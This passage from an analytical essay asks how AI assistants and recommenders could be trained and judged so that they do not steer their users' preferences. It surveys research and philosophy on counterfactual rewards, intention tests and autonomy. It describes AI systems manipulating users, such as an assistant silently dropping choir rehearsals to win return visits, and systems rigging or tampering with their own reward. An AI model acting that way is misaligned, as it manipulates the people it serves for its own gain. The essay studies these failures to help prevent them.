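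A developer could approximate this with a frozen preference model. Before the conversation starts, the software would save a profile of the user's known goals and tastes, and a separate model would predict how a person with that profile would rate each answer. The developer would train the assistant on these predictions and never on ratings the user gives after long exposure to it.

The user's messages could defeat this scheme. If the assistant has talked someone out of a trip, their next message will ask about something else, and a rating model that reads the conversation will treat the new request as what they want. The message corresponds to the mace skill. Hiding the conversation from the rating model would solve this problem, but then the model couldn't judge whether an answer was good.

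Carroll and colleagues described the underlying difficulty in 2023. Whoever draws the diagram has to decide where a person's preferences stop and their beliefs begin, and an AI system may not represent the world with those boundaries. They suggested that tools for examining a model's internals might help find the right nodes.

In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) made some progress on the related task of getting a language model's reports to respond to evidence but not to pressure, phrasing or the prestige of whoever is asking. They found directions in the model's internal activity that control its answer and its caveats, and a weaker one that controls its confidence. Their method requires no further training. It ties the model's report to the one it would have given in a neutral context, which serves much the same purpose as the default action.

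The method blocks one way the user can influence the model's answer, but preference shifts happen when the answer influences the user. The researchers also showed that these directions are sufficient to control the report, but not that they are the only ones that do.

MONA, the later method from Farquhar and colleagues, does not need to identify the user's preferences, because it excludes every gain that comes through a later step, whether or not that gain also comes through the preferences. No published work appears to have trained a chat assistant on a path-specific objective that singles out its users' preferences.

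### Testing whether a system meant to do it

Even without such training, developers can ask whether a finished system changes people in order to gain from it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that makes this testable. Someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. More generally, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. The paper proves that the test for an incentive in the diagram also applies to intention.

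Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarizing recommender would be a good test subject. If the experimenters arranged for left-wing users to move further left whatever they saw, a recommender that had been showing them right-wing articles in order to polarize them should stop doing so.

Ward and colleagues tried something similar on GPT-4 by changing the prompt. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the definition, this change shows that one of GPT-4's intentions in the first answer was to get an ambulance to the user.

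The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the request look more suspicious, but the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns more generally that behaviour reveals an agent's goal only under strong assumptions, such as perfect generalization to new environments, which are unlikely to hold for language models.

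Telling an assistant that it will, or won't, gain from a change in the user is also a poor test for steering. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a 2026 evaluation of leading language models, found that incentives that altered a task's payoffs changed the models' behavior, while incentives only described in the prompt appeared to have no effect. A more informative experiment would train two copies of an assistant, one on its users' actual ratings and the other on the ratings those users would have given under their original preferences, and then compare what each copy's users came to want.

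## Can a system be judged by the preferences its user would have had without it?

Evaluators can also judge a finished system's current behavior by what the user would now want if the system had not steered them, regardless of how its developers trained it.

Carroll and colleagues include this standard among their eight scoring rules, as the natural shifts reward:

*U*<sub>NS</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ<sub>t</sub> = θ | inaction) · *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>).

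The value of each step is an average over the states of mind the user might have been in by then without the system, weighted by how likely each is.

Suppose the news app's user has friends who are taking up quizzes, and let *p* be the chance that the user would have come to enjoy them by now without the app. A quiz clip then scores 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), while news still scores 0.6, so the app should serve quizzes if *p* is above 50%. If *p* is 80%, a quiz clip scores 0.78. If *p* is 10%, it scores only 0.36, even if the app has already turned the user into someone who enjoys 90% of quiz clips.

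Judging a system by the preferences its user would have had without it gives the system no credit for approval it produced by changing what the user wants. The standard still allows the user's preferences to develop in other ways, so it doesn't hold people to the preferences they started with.

### A reward in an envelope

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar idea in agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In the main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking earns 10 points and medicine earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child will ask the mother. The researchers call this process riggable, because the learner can push it towards the easier goal. If both parents would give the same answer, asking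 either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.

A learner that can't change the average of what it learns may still be able to make its goal easier to achieve. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally wants its own side to win. Before the flip, it can arrange to want the other side to win. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one it supports, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An assistant could likewise change what many of its users want without changing their average preferences.

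A designer can make a process uninfluenceable by tying the agent's goal to a world the agent can't affect, such as one where nobody switched it on. Suppose the designer tells an agent to maximize whatever reward is specified by a note that will be in an envelope in an hour. The agent can then write the note itself. If the designer instead tells it to maximize the reward the note would have specified had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing one.

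One test used a simulated robot that could walk to either parent to ask which career was right, to a pile of money, or to a stethoscope. When both parents would have said doctor, the ordinary robot avoided asking and took the money, because it still counted half of the money's value while it was undecided. The counterfactual robot went straight to the stethoscope. When the parents disagreed, the right career for the counterfactual robot depended on a default action, which the researchers chose and the robot couldn't change. They had made walking to the mother the default, so the robot treated banking as the right career. If the default had been walking to the father, the right career would have been medicine.

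*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses an agent that maximizes the reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent still gains from learning more about what people would have wanted, and it might seek this information in unwelcome ways, such as by interrogating them. It may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy.

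Users' complaints about a system are often corrections they would have had no reason to make without it. For example, a user who notices that quiz clips are taking up whole evenings may tell the app to stop. Everitt and colleagues suggest designing agents that don't resist when people change the agents' learning process, so that users can replace that process if it causes trouble.

### Without what, exactly?

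Suppose that after a year with a video app, a user wants to watch 60 minutes of clips an evening. Suppose too that researchers could find out what the same person would have wanted in four other situations (the numbers are invented):

| Alternative | Minutes wanted | Apparent effect of the app |
|---|---|---|
| No video app | 20 | 40 more |
| The same app with a random feed | 10 | 50 more |
| A rival's app | 75 | 15 fewer |
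| Last year's version of the app | 55 | 5 more |

All four figures can be correct. The first helps someone decide whether to use a video app, and the third helps them choose between two. Developers can use the last to see what their latest changes did, but it can look harmless every year while the total effect keeps growing. A company that can choose its own baseline has an obvious reason to choose the rival app. Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence in settings where inaction is especially hard to define.

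Even a random feed can reflect the influence of earlier recommenders, because it draws on whatever the site contains, and people who make videos tend to make what those recommenders rewarded. If the recommenders favoured gossip, a random sample will contain a lot of gossip, and the "natural" preferences that develop from it will lean towards gossip too.

Comparing users with people who have no assistant gets harder as assistants spread, because the people who still avoid them are unusual and live among people who use them. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which simple software agents encouraged cooperation only between certain pairs of people in a network, and overall cooperation rose. Taking away one person's assistant while their friends and employer keep theirs also doesn't recreate a world without assistants, much as having no phone today is different from having no phone in 1850.

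Even if the estimate is right, preferences that this system has not influenced may come from advertising, deprivation or another company's assistant. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholarship on how inequality shapes people's preferences about work, risk and standing up for themselves. Someone who has learned never to ask for a raise may dislike an assistant's suggestion to ask for one, and would still have disliked the idea without the assistant. The suggestion would score poorly under the standard, even if the person was later glad of it. Carroll and colleagues list this as a weakness, because a system that follows the standard gives up on helping people do better than they would have done anyway.

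An estimate of the preferences a user would have had without the system can also be wrong without anyone noticing. A developer can check a forecast of tomorrow's clicks against the actual clicks, but can never observe those preferences. In their simulation of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues could see how far off their user model was only because they had programmed the users.

### Derek becomes a poet

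Even a perfect estimate of the preferences a user would have had without the system would not rule out steering. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would rate each step of that life at −10.

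Suppose that Derek now would rate each step as a poet at +10 and each step of his present life at 0 (both numbers are invented). Without the assistant, he would keep both his present life and his ambition, so the standard uses these ratings. Ten steps as a poet then score 100, and ten steps of being left alone score 0. The assistant therefore does best under the standard by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though Derek the poet would rate those ten steps at −100.

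Someone who values achievement above happiness may think the assistant is right to push Derek. But the assistant has still changed what he wants, and that change wouldn't have happened without it. A system that maximized the sum of moment-by-moment satisfaction would leave Derek alone, although the same rule would lead it to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Under the preferences he would have had without the assistant, this outcome scores 0, the best possible score, compared with −1 before. The anxious man rates it at −5, because he is worried and still missing his target.

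The standard excludes what a system loses by changing its user as well as what it gains, so it can also hide harm that ordinary training would reveal. In the earlier clickbait example, trusting readers click 80% of clickbait headlines and 60% of ordinary ones, and disillusioned readers click at most 30% of either. Because the reader would still be trusting without clickbait, the standard scores ten sessions of clickbait at 8.0 and ten sessions of ordinary headlines at 6.0. The clickbait would actually get at most 0.8 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.5 clicks.

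A developer could fix this case by letting the reader's trust change as it does in reality and replacing only their tastes, much as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty on the simulated news site. That requires separating trust from taste in the data, which is difficult when both show up as clicks.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, which allows only policies that leave the user's state of mind to develop exactly as it would if the system did nothing. This protects Derek and the clickbait reader. But in most of the paper's examples, the only policy that passes is to do nothing, which would make a tutor or therapist of little use.

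### What experiments can estimate

Several methods can each supply part of the missing comparison.

| Method | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the assistant from a random holdout group | Its average effect on people like them | Effects that reach the holdout group through other people |
| Release a feature to random groups on different dates | Its average effect before everyone has it | Slower effects |
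| Record preferences before first use | What each person wanted at the start | How they would have changed anyway |
| Ask again after a break from the assistant | Which changes last without it | Whether a lasting change is a good one |
| Explain the influence, then ask | Whether people accept how it worked | Effects nobody has discovered |

With a staggered release, people still waiting for the feature serve as a comparison group for those who already have it. If each group's preferences shift soon after its own start date, a change in fashion is an unlikely explanation.

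Recording preferences before people use the system is difficult because, according to evidence Kanwal and Tran review, asking people what they want helps to shape the answer. Stated preferences depend on the order of the questions and on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Researchers should therefore ask users and the holdout group the same questions in the same form. They could also leave some people out of the first survey to see whether answering it had any effect.

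Telling people how a system influenced them, then asking whether they approve, comes closest to testing for manipulation. The film assistant from the section on memory could tell its viewer that it had offered eight crime films for every two comedies because of a single request. But people tend to come to like what they have chosen, so a viewer who has watched crime films for a year may approve too easily. Researchers could describe the same practice to people in the holdout group, whose tastes the assistant could not have changed directly. Someone outside the company should write the description, since its wording could sway the answers.

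These comparisons between groups give averages, which don't show what any one person would have wanted. Suppose a company withholds its assistant from some people for a year, then asks everyone whether they would rather spend a free evening alone or with others. In the holdout group 30% choose to be alone, compared with 40% of users, including Maria. If the assistant only moved people towards being alone, there is a 75% chance (30/40) that someone like Maria would have chosen it anyway. But the assistant might have made everyone who would have chosen to be alone more sociable, while moving a different 40% of people the other way. The averages would be the same, but Maria would certainly have chosen company without the assistant.

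Records of earlier preferences can narrow the range. Suppose Maria preferred company at the start and now prefers to be alone. Suppose also that 5% of the holdout group and 20% of users who started with her preference have made the same change. The chance that a user who changed as she did would have changed without the assistant is then at most one in four. A developer has good reason to discount her satisfaction with evenings alone, but not to assume that she would certainly have wanted company without the assistant.

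Using the average for everyone also serves some users badly. Suppose 30% of the news app's users would have come to love quizzes without the app, and the app can't tell which users those are. A quiz clip then scores 0.48 and the app should serve everyone news, which is the wrong choice for those 30%.

### Asking people what they want to want

Experiments can show that an assistant changed someone's tastes, but not whether the person minds, and some users welcome such changes. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin raise this objection to several proposed remedies in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They argue that a system also needs to know its users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on the dishes. The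 counterfactual standard would give a recommender no credit for creating that taste, even though the author wanted it.

People can also care how a change comes about. Derek might want to be a poet and still not want software to talk him into it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such wishes directly, and suggest having its reward functions score changes from one state of mind to another.

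Many fields define a person's interests as what they would want with full information, rational reflection and no pressure. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. The same could be true of "without the system", since some people might rather have their interests defined by what they would want after a year with a good teacher than after a year on their own.

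Ashton and Franklin suggest two ways to learn what changes users would accept. If a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it could ask permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. Asking about every item would soon become tiresome, so a site would probably have to ask about broad kinds of change. The recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred. A user whose history suggests a fondness for 1970s musicals could confirm or deny this, and if they denied it, the recommender could treat the evidence as a fluke.

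Meta-preferences can shift too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change the user's preferences with permission. They don't know how easy this would be. If Alice's assistant soothes away her wish to resist her cravings, she will probably give it permission to help her eat badly.

According to philosophical work cited in the paper, meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, but a chronic illness can change the wish itself. Months of conversation with an assistant trained to reassure people might also affect that wish.

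Developers can ask about meta-preferences before people start using a system, then compare users' later answers with those of a holdout group. If 40% of the holdout group and 70% of users say they would welcome a feed that changes their tastes, using the feed has led some people to approve of its influence. The developer then has to estimate which users would have approved without using the feed, and the group averages can't identify them.

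## When a person's preferences change, which of them should count?

Even if researchers knew exactly what each user would have wanted without an assistant, they would still have to decide how much those preferences matter. Philosophers have argued about changing preferences for decades, mostly with new parents, addicts and converts in mind.

Nadia, an invented user, used to sing in a choir on Sundays. She has left the choir and now spends Sundays writing stories with her assistant, which she likes better. In the open version of this example, she asked for a new hobby, and the assistant suggested writing, explained why, and kept reminding her of rehearsals. In the hidden version, training rewarded the assistant for return visits, and it learned to leave rehearsals out of her weekly plan and praise everything she wrote. In both versions, Nadia now knows how her preference changed and says she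 is glad it did.

### Nadia now, Nadia last year, and an average of the two

One answer is that the person's present preferences should count. Nadia now wants to write, so the assistant should help her write. She is the one who has to live through Sunday, and nobody else has to rank her past preferences against her present ones.

Letting the present self decide works badly in cases of temptation. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media at 1 p.m. By 1:05 this person wants thirty minutes, and by 1:31 they wish they had stopped after five. If the present self decides every time, the person ends up with the outcome they ranked last both before and after the temptation.

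Another answer, which decision theorists call resolute choice, is that people should pick the plan that best serves their preferences at the time and then follow it exactly. On this view, the social media session would be limited to five minutes, and Nadia would have to return to the choir if she had planned on a lifetime of singing. Pettigrew objects that this would make it irrational ever to form a new preference and act on it, and doubts that the "dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

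People can also bind themselves by removing an option in advance, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Many theorists of autonomy think that removing an option someone would have chosen makes that person less autonomous. Whether Alice's instruction made her less autonomous may depend on whether autonomy belongs to her whole life or to her at each moment, which Pettigrew leaves open.

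When temptation briefly changes a person's preferences, most people think the ones held in calmer moments should count. L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about changes that last. A person without children may prefer a life of friends and volunteering, while knowing that if they adopted a child they would come to prefer family life. Each set of preferences favors the life in which the person would hold it. Paul also argues that people can't know in advance what such an experience will be like for them, so trying harder to imagine it doesn't settle which preferences should count. Asking which preferences the person would prefer to have may not settle it either, because Pettigrew expects that those higher-order preferences would change too.

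Pettigrew's own solution is to average. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, which summarizes a 2019 book by Pettigrew, treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. Whichever self has to make a decision should use a weighted average of what the past, present and future selves value. Suppose that Nadia's two selves would rate a Sunday as follows:

| | Choir | Stories |
|---|---|---|
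| Nadia last year | 8 | 3 |
| Nadia now | 4 | 9 |

With equal weights, both activities average 6. Stories rank higher if Nadia's present preferences get any extra weight, and the choir does if last year's do, so the ranking depends entirely on the choice of weights.

Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward, but they worry that people who reassess the weights at each decision will make inconsistent plans. Suppose that Nadia always gives her present self 60% of the weight. Last year, she would have chosen the choir for this year, by a weighted average of 6.4 to 5.4. This year she chooses stories by 6.6 to 5.6 and abandons the plan. The average also assumes that a rating of 8 means the same thing from each self. And if longer-lasting selves get more weight, an assistant can increase the weight of the preferences it produces by changing people early.

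### What an ideal Nadia would want

Another approach asks what Nadia would want under ideal conditions, rather than what she actually wanted before or after her preferences changed. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows everything. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that machines should pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

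This fits many ordinary judgements. If Nadia left the choir because she wrongly believed it had disbanded, most people would say she still wants to sing. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, nobody can put a person into the ideal state and ask what they want.

Describing the ideal state also requires answering disputed questions. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives the example of someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. Whether this person would agree to the higher payment if fully rational depends on whether it is irrational to care much less about one's old age than about the present, and economists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about that. Similarly, it is unclear whether an ideal version of Nadia would still enjoy praise.

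### How the preference came about

As they stand, none of these accounts distinguishes between the two versions of Nadia's story, because her preferences before and after are the same in both. Historical accounts of autonomy do, because they depend on how a preference formed.

The best known historical account of autonomy comes from the philosopher John Christman. It grew out of the higher-order theories of Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, and Quante (2012) considers its historical component a crucial advance on them in *Autonomous by default*. In the original formulation, which Alfred Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had. Christman also requires that nothing inhibited the person's reflection, and that the reflection was minimally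 rational and free of self-deception. In a later version, the test is whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after thinking hard about how it arose.

In the open version, Nadia watched her taste develop and didn't mind. In the hidden version, whether she objects depends on when she reflects. A year ago, she might well have objected to seeing rehearsals disappear from her plan, but now, told the same facts, she doesn't. Pettigrew sees a general dilemma for accounts based on endorsement. If people need only endorse their desires at the time they have them, some addicts count as autonomous, but if they must endorse them beforehand, many happy parents don't. Christman's extra conditions help, because months of unearned praise could plausibly impair Nadia's judgement of the assistant that supplied it. But someone still has to decide what counts as impairing reflection. Christman's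 *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* also takes up the problem that such tests seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines preferences with one kind of suspect history. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, which people unconsciously adjust to fit the options they have. He contrasts it with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. In the hidden version, the assistant reduced the options Nadia had in view, and her preferences may have adjusted to match. Restoring the reminders for a few months would partly test this. If she drifts back to the choir, her preference for stories depended on not thinking about singing.

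Adapting one's preferences to fewer options isn't always a bad sign. Someone who loses their voice to illness and gradually comes to love writing has adapted in this way, perhaps without noticing, but few people would call that love inauthentic.

One objection to any historical test is that every preference has outside causes. Nadia may love choirs because her mother took her to one when she was six. She didn't choose that either, so if outside causes disqualify her taste for stories, they disqualify her love of choirs too.

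The usual reply is that the test concerns how an outside cause works. Pettigrew reads Kant as requiring an autonomous person's preferences to arise from the will alone, but later philosophers dropped this demand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have mostly tried to show that social ties are compatible with deciding one's own course. Some influences leave people able to notice, judge and reject them, while others work only as long as people don't do so. I find this reply convincing for adults, but it is harder to apply to childhood. A six-year-old can't judge a choir, so the test has to rely on what the child thinks later as an adult.

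Nora Ammann applies a similar idea to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, which argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how the change happens, not on whether the new values are good. An example of legitimate change is a person who suspects that there is something valuable in jazz and keeps going to concerts until they love it. The change is illegitimate if a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Ammann bases this distinction on how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Ammann also considers someone who becomes obsessed with jazz through a recommender's videos, and finds this neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

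The ability to stop can't be the whole test, since people sometimes have good reason to make a change hard to abandon, as Alice did. But it is a practical test because a developer can check it, for example by looking at whether Nadia's assistant offered her an easy way to bring rehearsals back into her plan.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) offers a stricter standard. It argues that rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, undermines people's ownership of their views. The only general model it finds for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy is Socratic philosophical inquiry. That standard may suit an assistant discussing politics, but most tastes would fail it, since hardly anyone comes to like choirs, for example, through reasoning.

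### Nadia says she is glad

Governments face a version of this problem when they use nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would later judge themselves better off, given time to reflect without bias. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out a weakness in this test. Pettigrew illustrates it with a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a reluctant person to adopt a child. The new parent loves the child, learns about the campaign and is glad of it, so the campaign passes the test even though it seems plainly wrong.

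But the influence produced both the change and the approval, so the approval is weak evidence that the change was good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all changes like Nadia's are good for people, people endorse 90% of the good ones, and the assistant's influence also gets them to endorse 85% of the bad ones. Learning that Nadia endorses hers then raises the chance that it was good from 50% to only 51%. Her endorsement would be stronger evidence if people were more likely to withhold approval from bad changes. If they endorsed just 30% of the bad ones, it would raise the chance to 75%.

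Pettigrew argues that a simple test based on asking people both before and after the change also fails. One gap is that it leaves out the views of the person Nadia would otherwise have become, who might have been conducting the choir by now.

The bad history of Nadia's taste gives her a reason to reconsider it, but it doesn't entitle the assistant or anyone else to override her and force her back to rehearsals. What the assistant should do this Sunday and what its training should reward are separate questions. The assistant can help her write, because that is what she wants, and restore the rehearsal reminders, while its developer doesn't reward it for having changed her mind. The developer would also have to exclude her later satisfaction with the stories from the reward, since otherwise the assistant would still be rewarded indirectly for the change.

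### Eight ways to keep score

To define a training score, designers have to turn some answer to these questions into a rule. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight such rules. Each adds up the values of all steps from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1, except where the table shows otherwise. *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*t*) is the value that a user in state of mind θ gives to step *t*.

| Rule | What the system maximizes | Appeal | Failure |
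|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *R*<sub>current θ</sub>(*t*) | The person living through a moment judges it | Rewards making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Σ *R*<sub>final θ</sub>(*t*) | People often judge better in hindsight | Gives the system a free hand to shape the judge |
| Initial reward | Σ *R*<sub>initial θ</sub>(*t*) | Changing the judge gains nothing | Can lock people in, or make their later selves miserable |
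| Natural shifts reward | Σ of the average *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*t*) over the states of mind expected under inaction | Leaves room for ordinary change | No credit for helping people do better than that, and it can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave θ to develop as under inaction | Rules out influence | Often permits only inaction |
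| Myopic reward | *R*<sub>current θ</sub>(*t*) for the next step alone | Prevents slow, planned influence | Allows influence that pays at once, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Σ *R*<sub>chosen θ</sub>(*t*) | Works well if someone can identify the right preferences | Someone has to choose them, and serving them can still change the user for the worse |
| Unambiguous desirability | No sum. Every reachable version of the user must like the result at least as much as inaction | No version of the person loses out | Often permits only inaction |

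Several rows in the table match positions in the philosophical debate. Initial reward uses the earlier self's preferences, and privileged reward could represent those of an ideal self. But none of the rules considers a preference's history the way Christman does. Constrained real-time reward comes closest, but it would treat the open and hidden versions of Nadia's story alike, because the assistant changed her preferences in both.

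### Locking people in, and winning them over

Initial reward can lock in preferences that the user would have outgrown, as with Charlie and the therapy chatbot. It can also bring back preferences that the user has already dropped. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when the developer measured his preferences and later recovered, the system would try to convert him back. Measuring preferences again every year may not help, because a person the system has kept in one state of mind will probably ask to stay there. Carroll and colleagues adapted the term "lock-in" from discussions of whether advanced AI could freeze the values of whole societies.

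In one example, a human and a robot play a cooking game where they make soup, which takes three onions and one plate. The human comes to enjoy whichever task they do. Suppose the human starts out enjoying only delivering plates. Delivering a single onion would split their enjoyment evenly between the two tasks. A robot that maximizes reward under the human's initial preferences therefore has an incentive to block the human from ever putting an onion in the pot, even when the human's help with onions would benefit the team.

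Real-time reward would lead the robot to block the human too, but for the opposite purpose. Someone who loves onions has three enjoyable deliveries per soup, and someone who loves plates has one. So the robot blocks the plates until the human gives in and starts carrying onions.

Final reward scores every earlier step by the preferences the user has at the end. Converting Bob is therefore worth doing even if there is only one step, because the score depends on his preferences after the conversion. For Derek, the best plan is to push him into poetry until the last step and then stop, presumably so that he ends up longing to be a poet again and approves of all the steps he spent hating it.

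The researchers think this resembles the standard way of training chat assistants on human ratings, in which people judge an answer after reading all of it. By then, flattery or concealment in the answer may already have affected their judgment.

### A veto for every version of the user

Unambiguous desirability is the researchers' own proposal, and it permits influence when every version of the person would welcome the result. A policy π passes if

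*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total value as judged in state of mind θ. A state of mind is reachable if some policy could lead to it. From the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve on for any version without making it worse for another. The full rule, which the researchers call ParetoUD, therefore never requires anyone to compare one self's points with another's.

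Relying on what every version of a person agrees on works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they chose, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career.

It works less well for Diana, the tired user with the AI personal trainer. Tired Diana gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Energized Diana gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge. Tired Diana rates every nudge 110 points below being left alone, even at times when she would be energized, so no later benefit can make up for a nudge and the trainer has to leave her on the couch. Whenever two versions of a person disagree about every available action in this way, inaction is the only option that passes.

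The rule also gives a veto to versions of the person who may never exist. If an assistant could make someone fanatically opposed to vaccines, that version of the person can veto a reminder about a flu shot, even if the assistant would never make that change. The rule may therefore be more restrictive for an assistant that has more ways of changing people.

Requiring unanimity doesn't guarantee a good result either. The assistant that makes a man anxious about dehydration passes this test, because every version of him prefers drinking two units a day to drinking one. The anxious man's worry lowers his score by the same amount whether he drinks one unit or two, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

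### Caution or judgement

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a difficult tradeoff. Designers can limit a system to actions that are unambiguously beneficial, which often means it does little, or they can make contestable moral judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting them wrong.

The failure of eight rules doesn't prove that others would fail too, and the researchers say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. Comparing Diana with Bob makes a stronger case. Their stories have the same mathematical structure, so a rule that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and nobody should want the recommender to convert Bob.

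That argument depends on what the numbers leave out. A developer could also record whether the system hid options or told the truth, and whether the user could stop the process. The researchers doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant, and deciding which of these facts matter is a moral judgement. But people who disagree about whether Nadia should sing or write might still agree that her assistant shouldn't have dropped her rehearsals without telling her. I think a training rule is more likely to work if it relies on judgements like that. Caution involves moral judgement too, because treating inaction as the standard favours the way people's lives are already going.

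In a 2026 reply to the paper, Kanwal and Tran argue that unambiguous desirability is trivial because inaction always satisfies it. This criticism is a little unfair, since the full rule rejects inaction whenever another option is better for one version of the person and worse for none, as in Taylor's case. They propose instead to improve the user's estimated well-being within a set of limits, including the cap on preference shifts described earlier.

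One of these limits requires that people, looking back from their final state of mind, endorse what happened. Alice's assistant would pass, since she ends up truly satisfied. Another restricts how much a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values can conflict. It is meant to bring everyday choices into line with deeper commitments, but the suggested measures only record how far these layers disagree. An assistant could therefore satisfy this limit either by helping Alice eat well or by talking her out of caring about her health. This leaves the prevention of manipulation mostly to the cap.

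Preferences can also shift without any assistant trying to change them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examined people's moral judgements over repeated sessions and asked which period's judgements an AI system should follow. Some participants considered fewer features of each case as the sessions went on. Their later answers deserve more weight if they had worked out what mattered to them, but their earlier answers do if they had stopped considering all the information. A developer who sees only the answers can't tell which happened.
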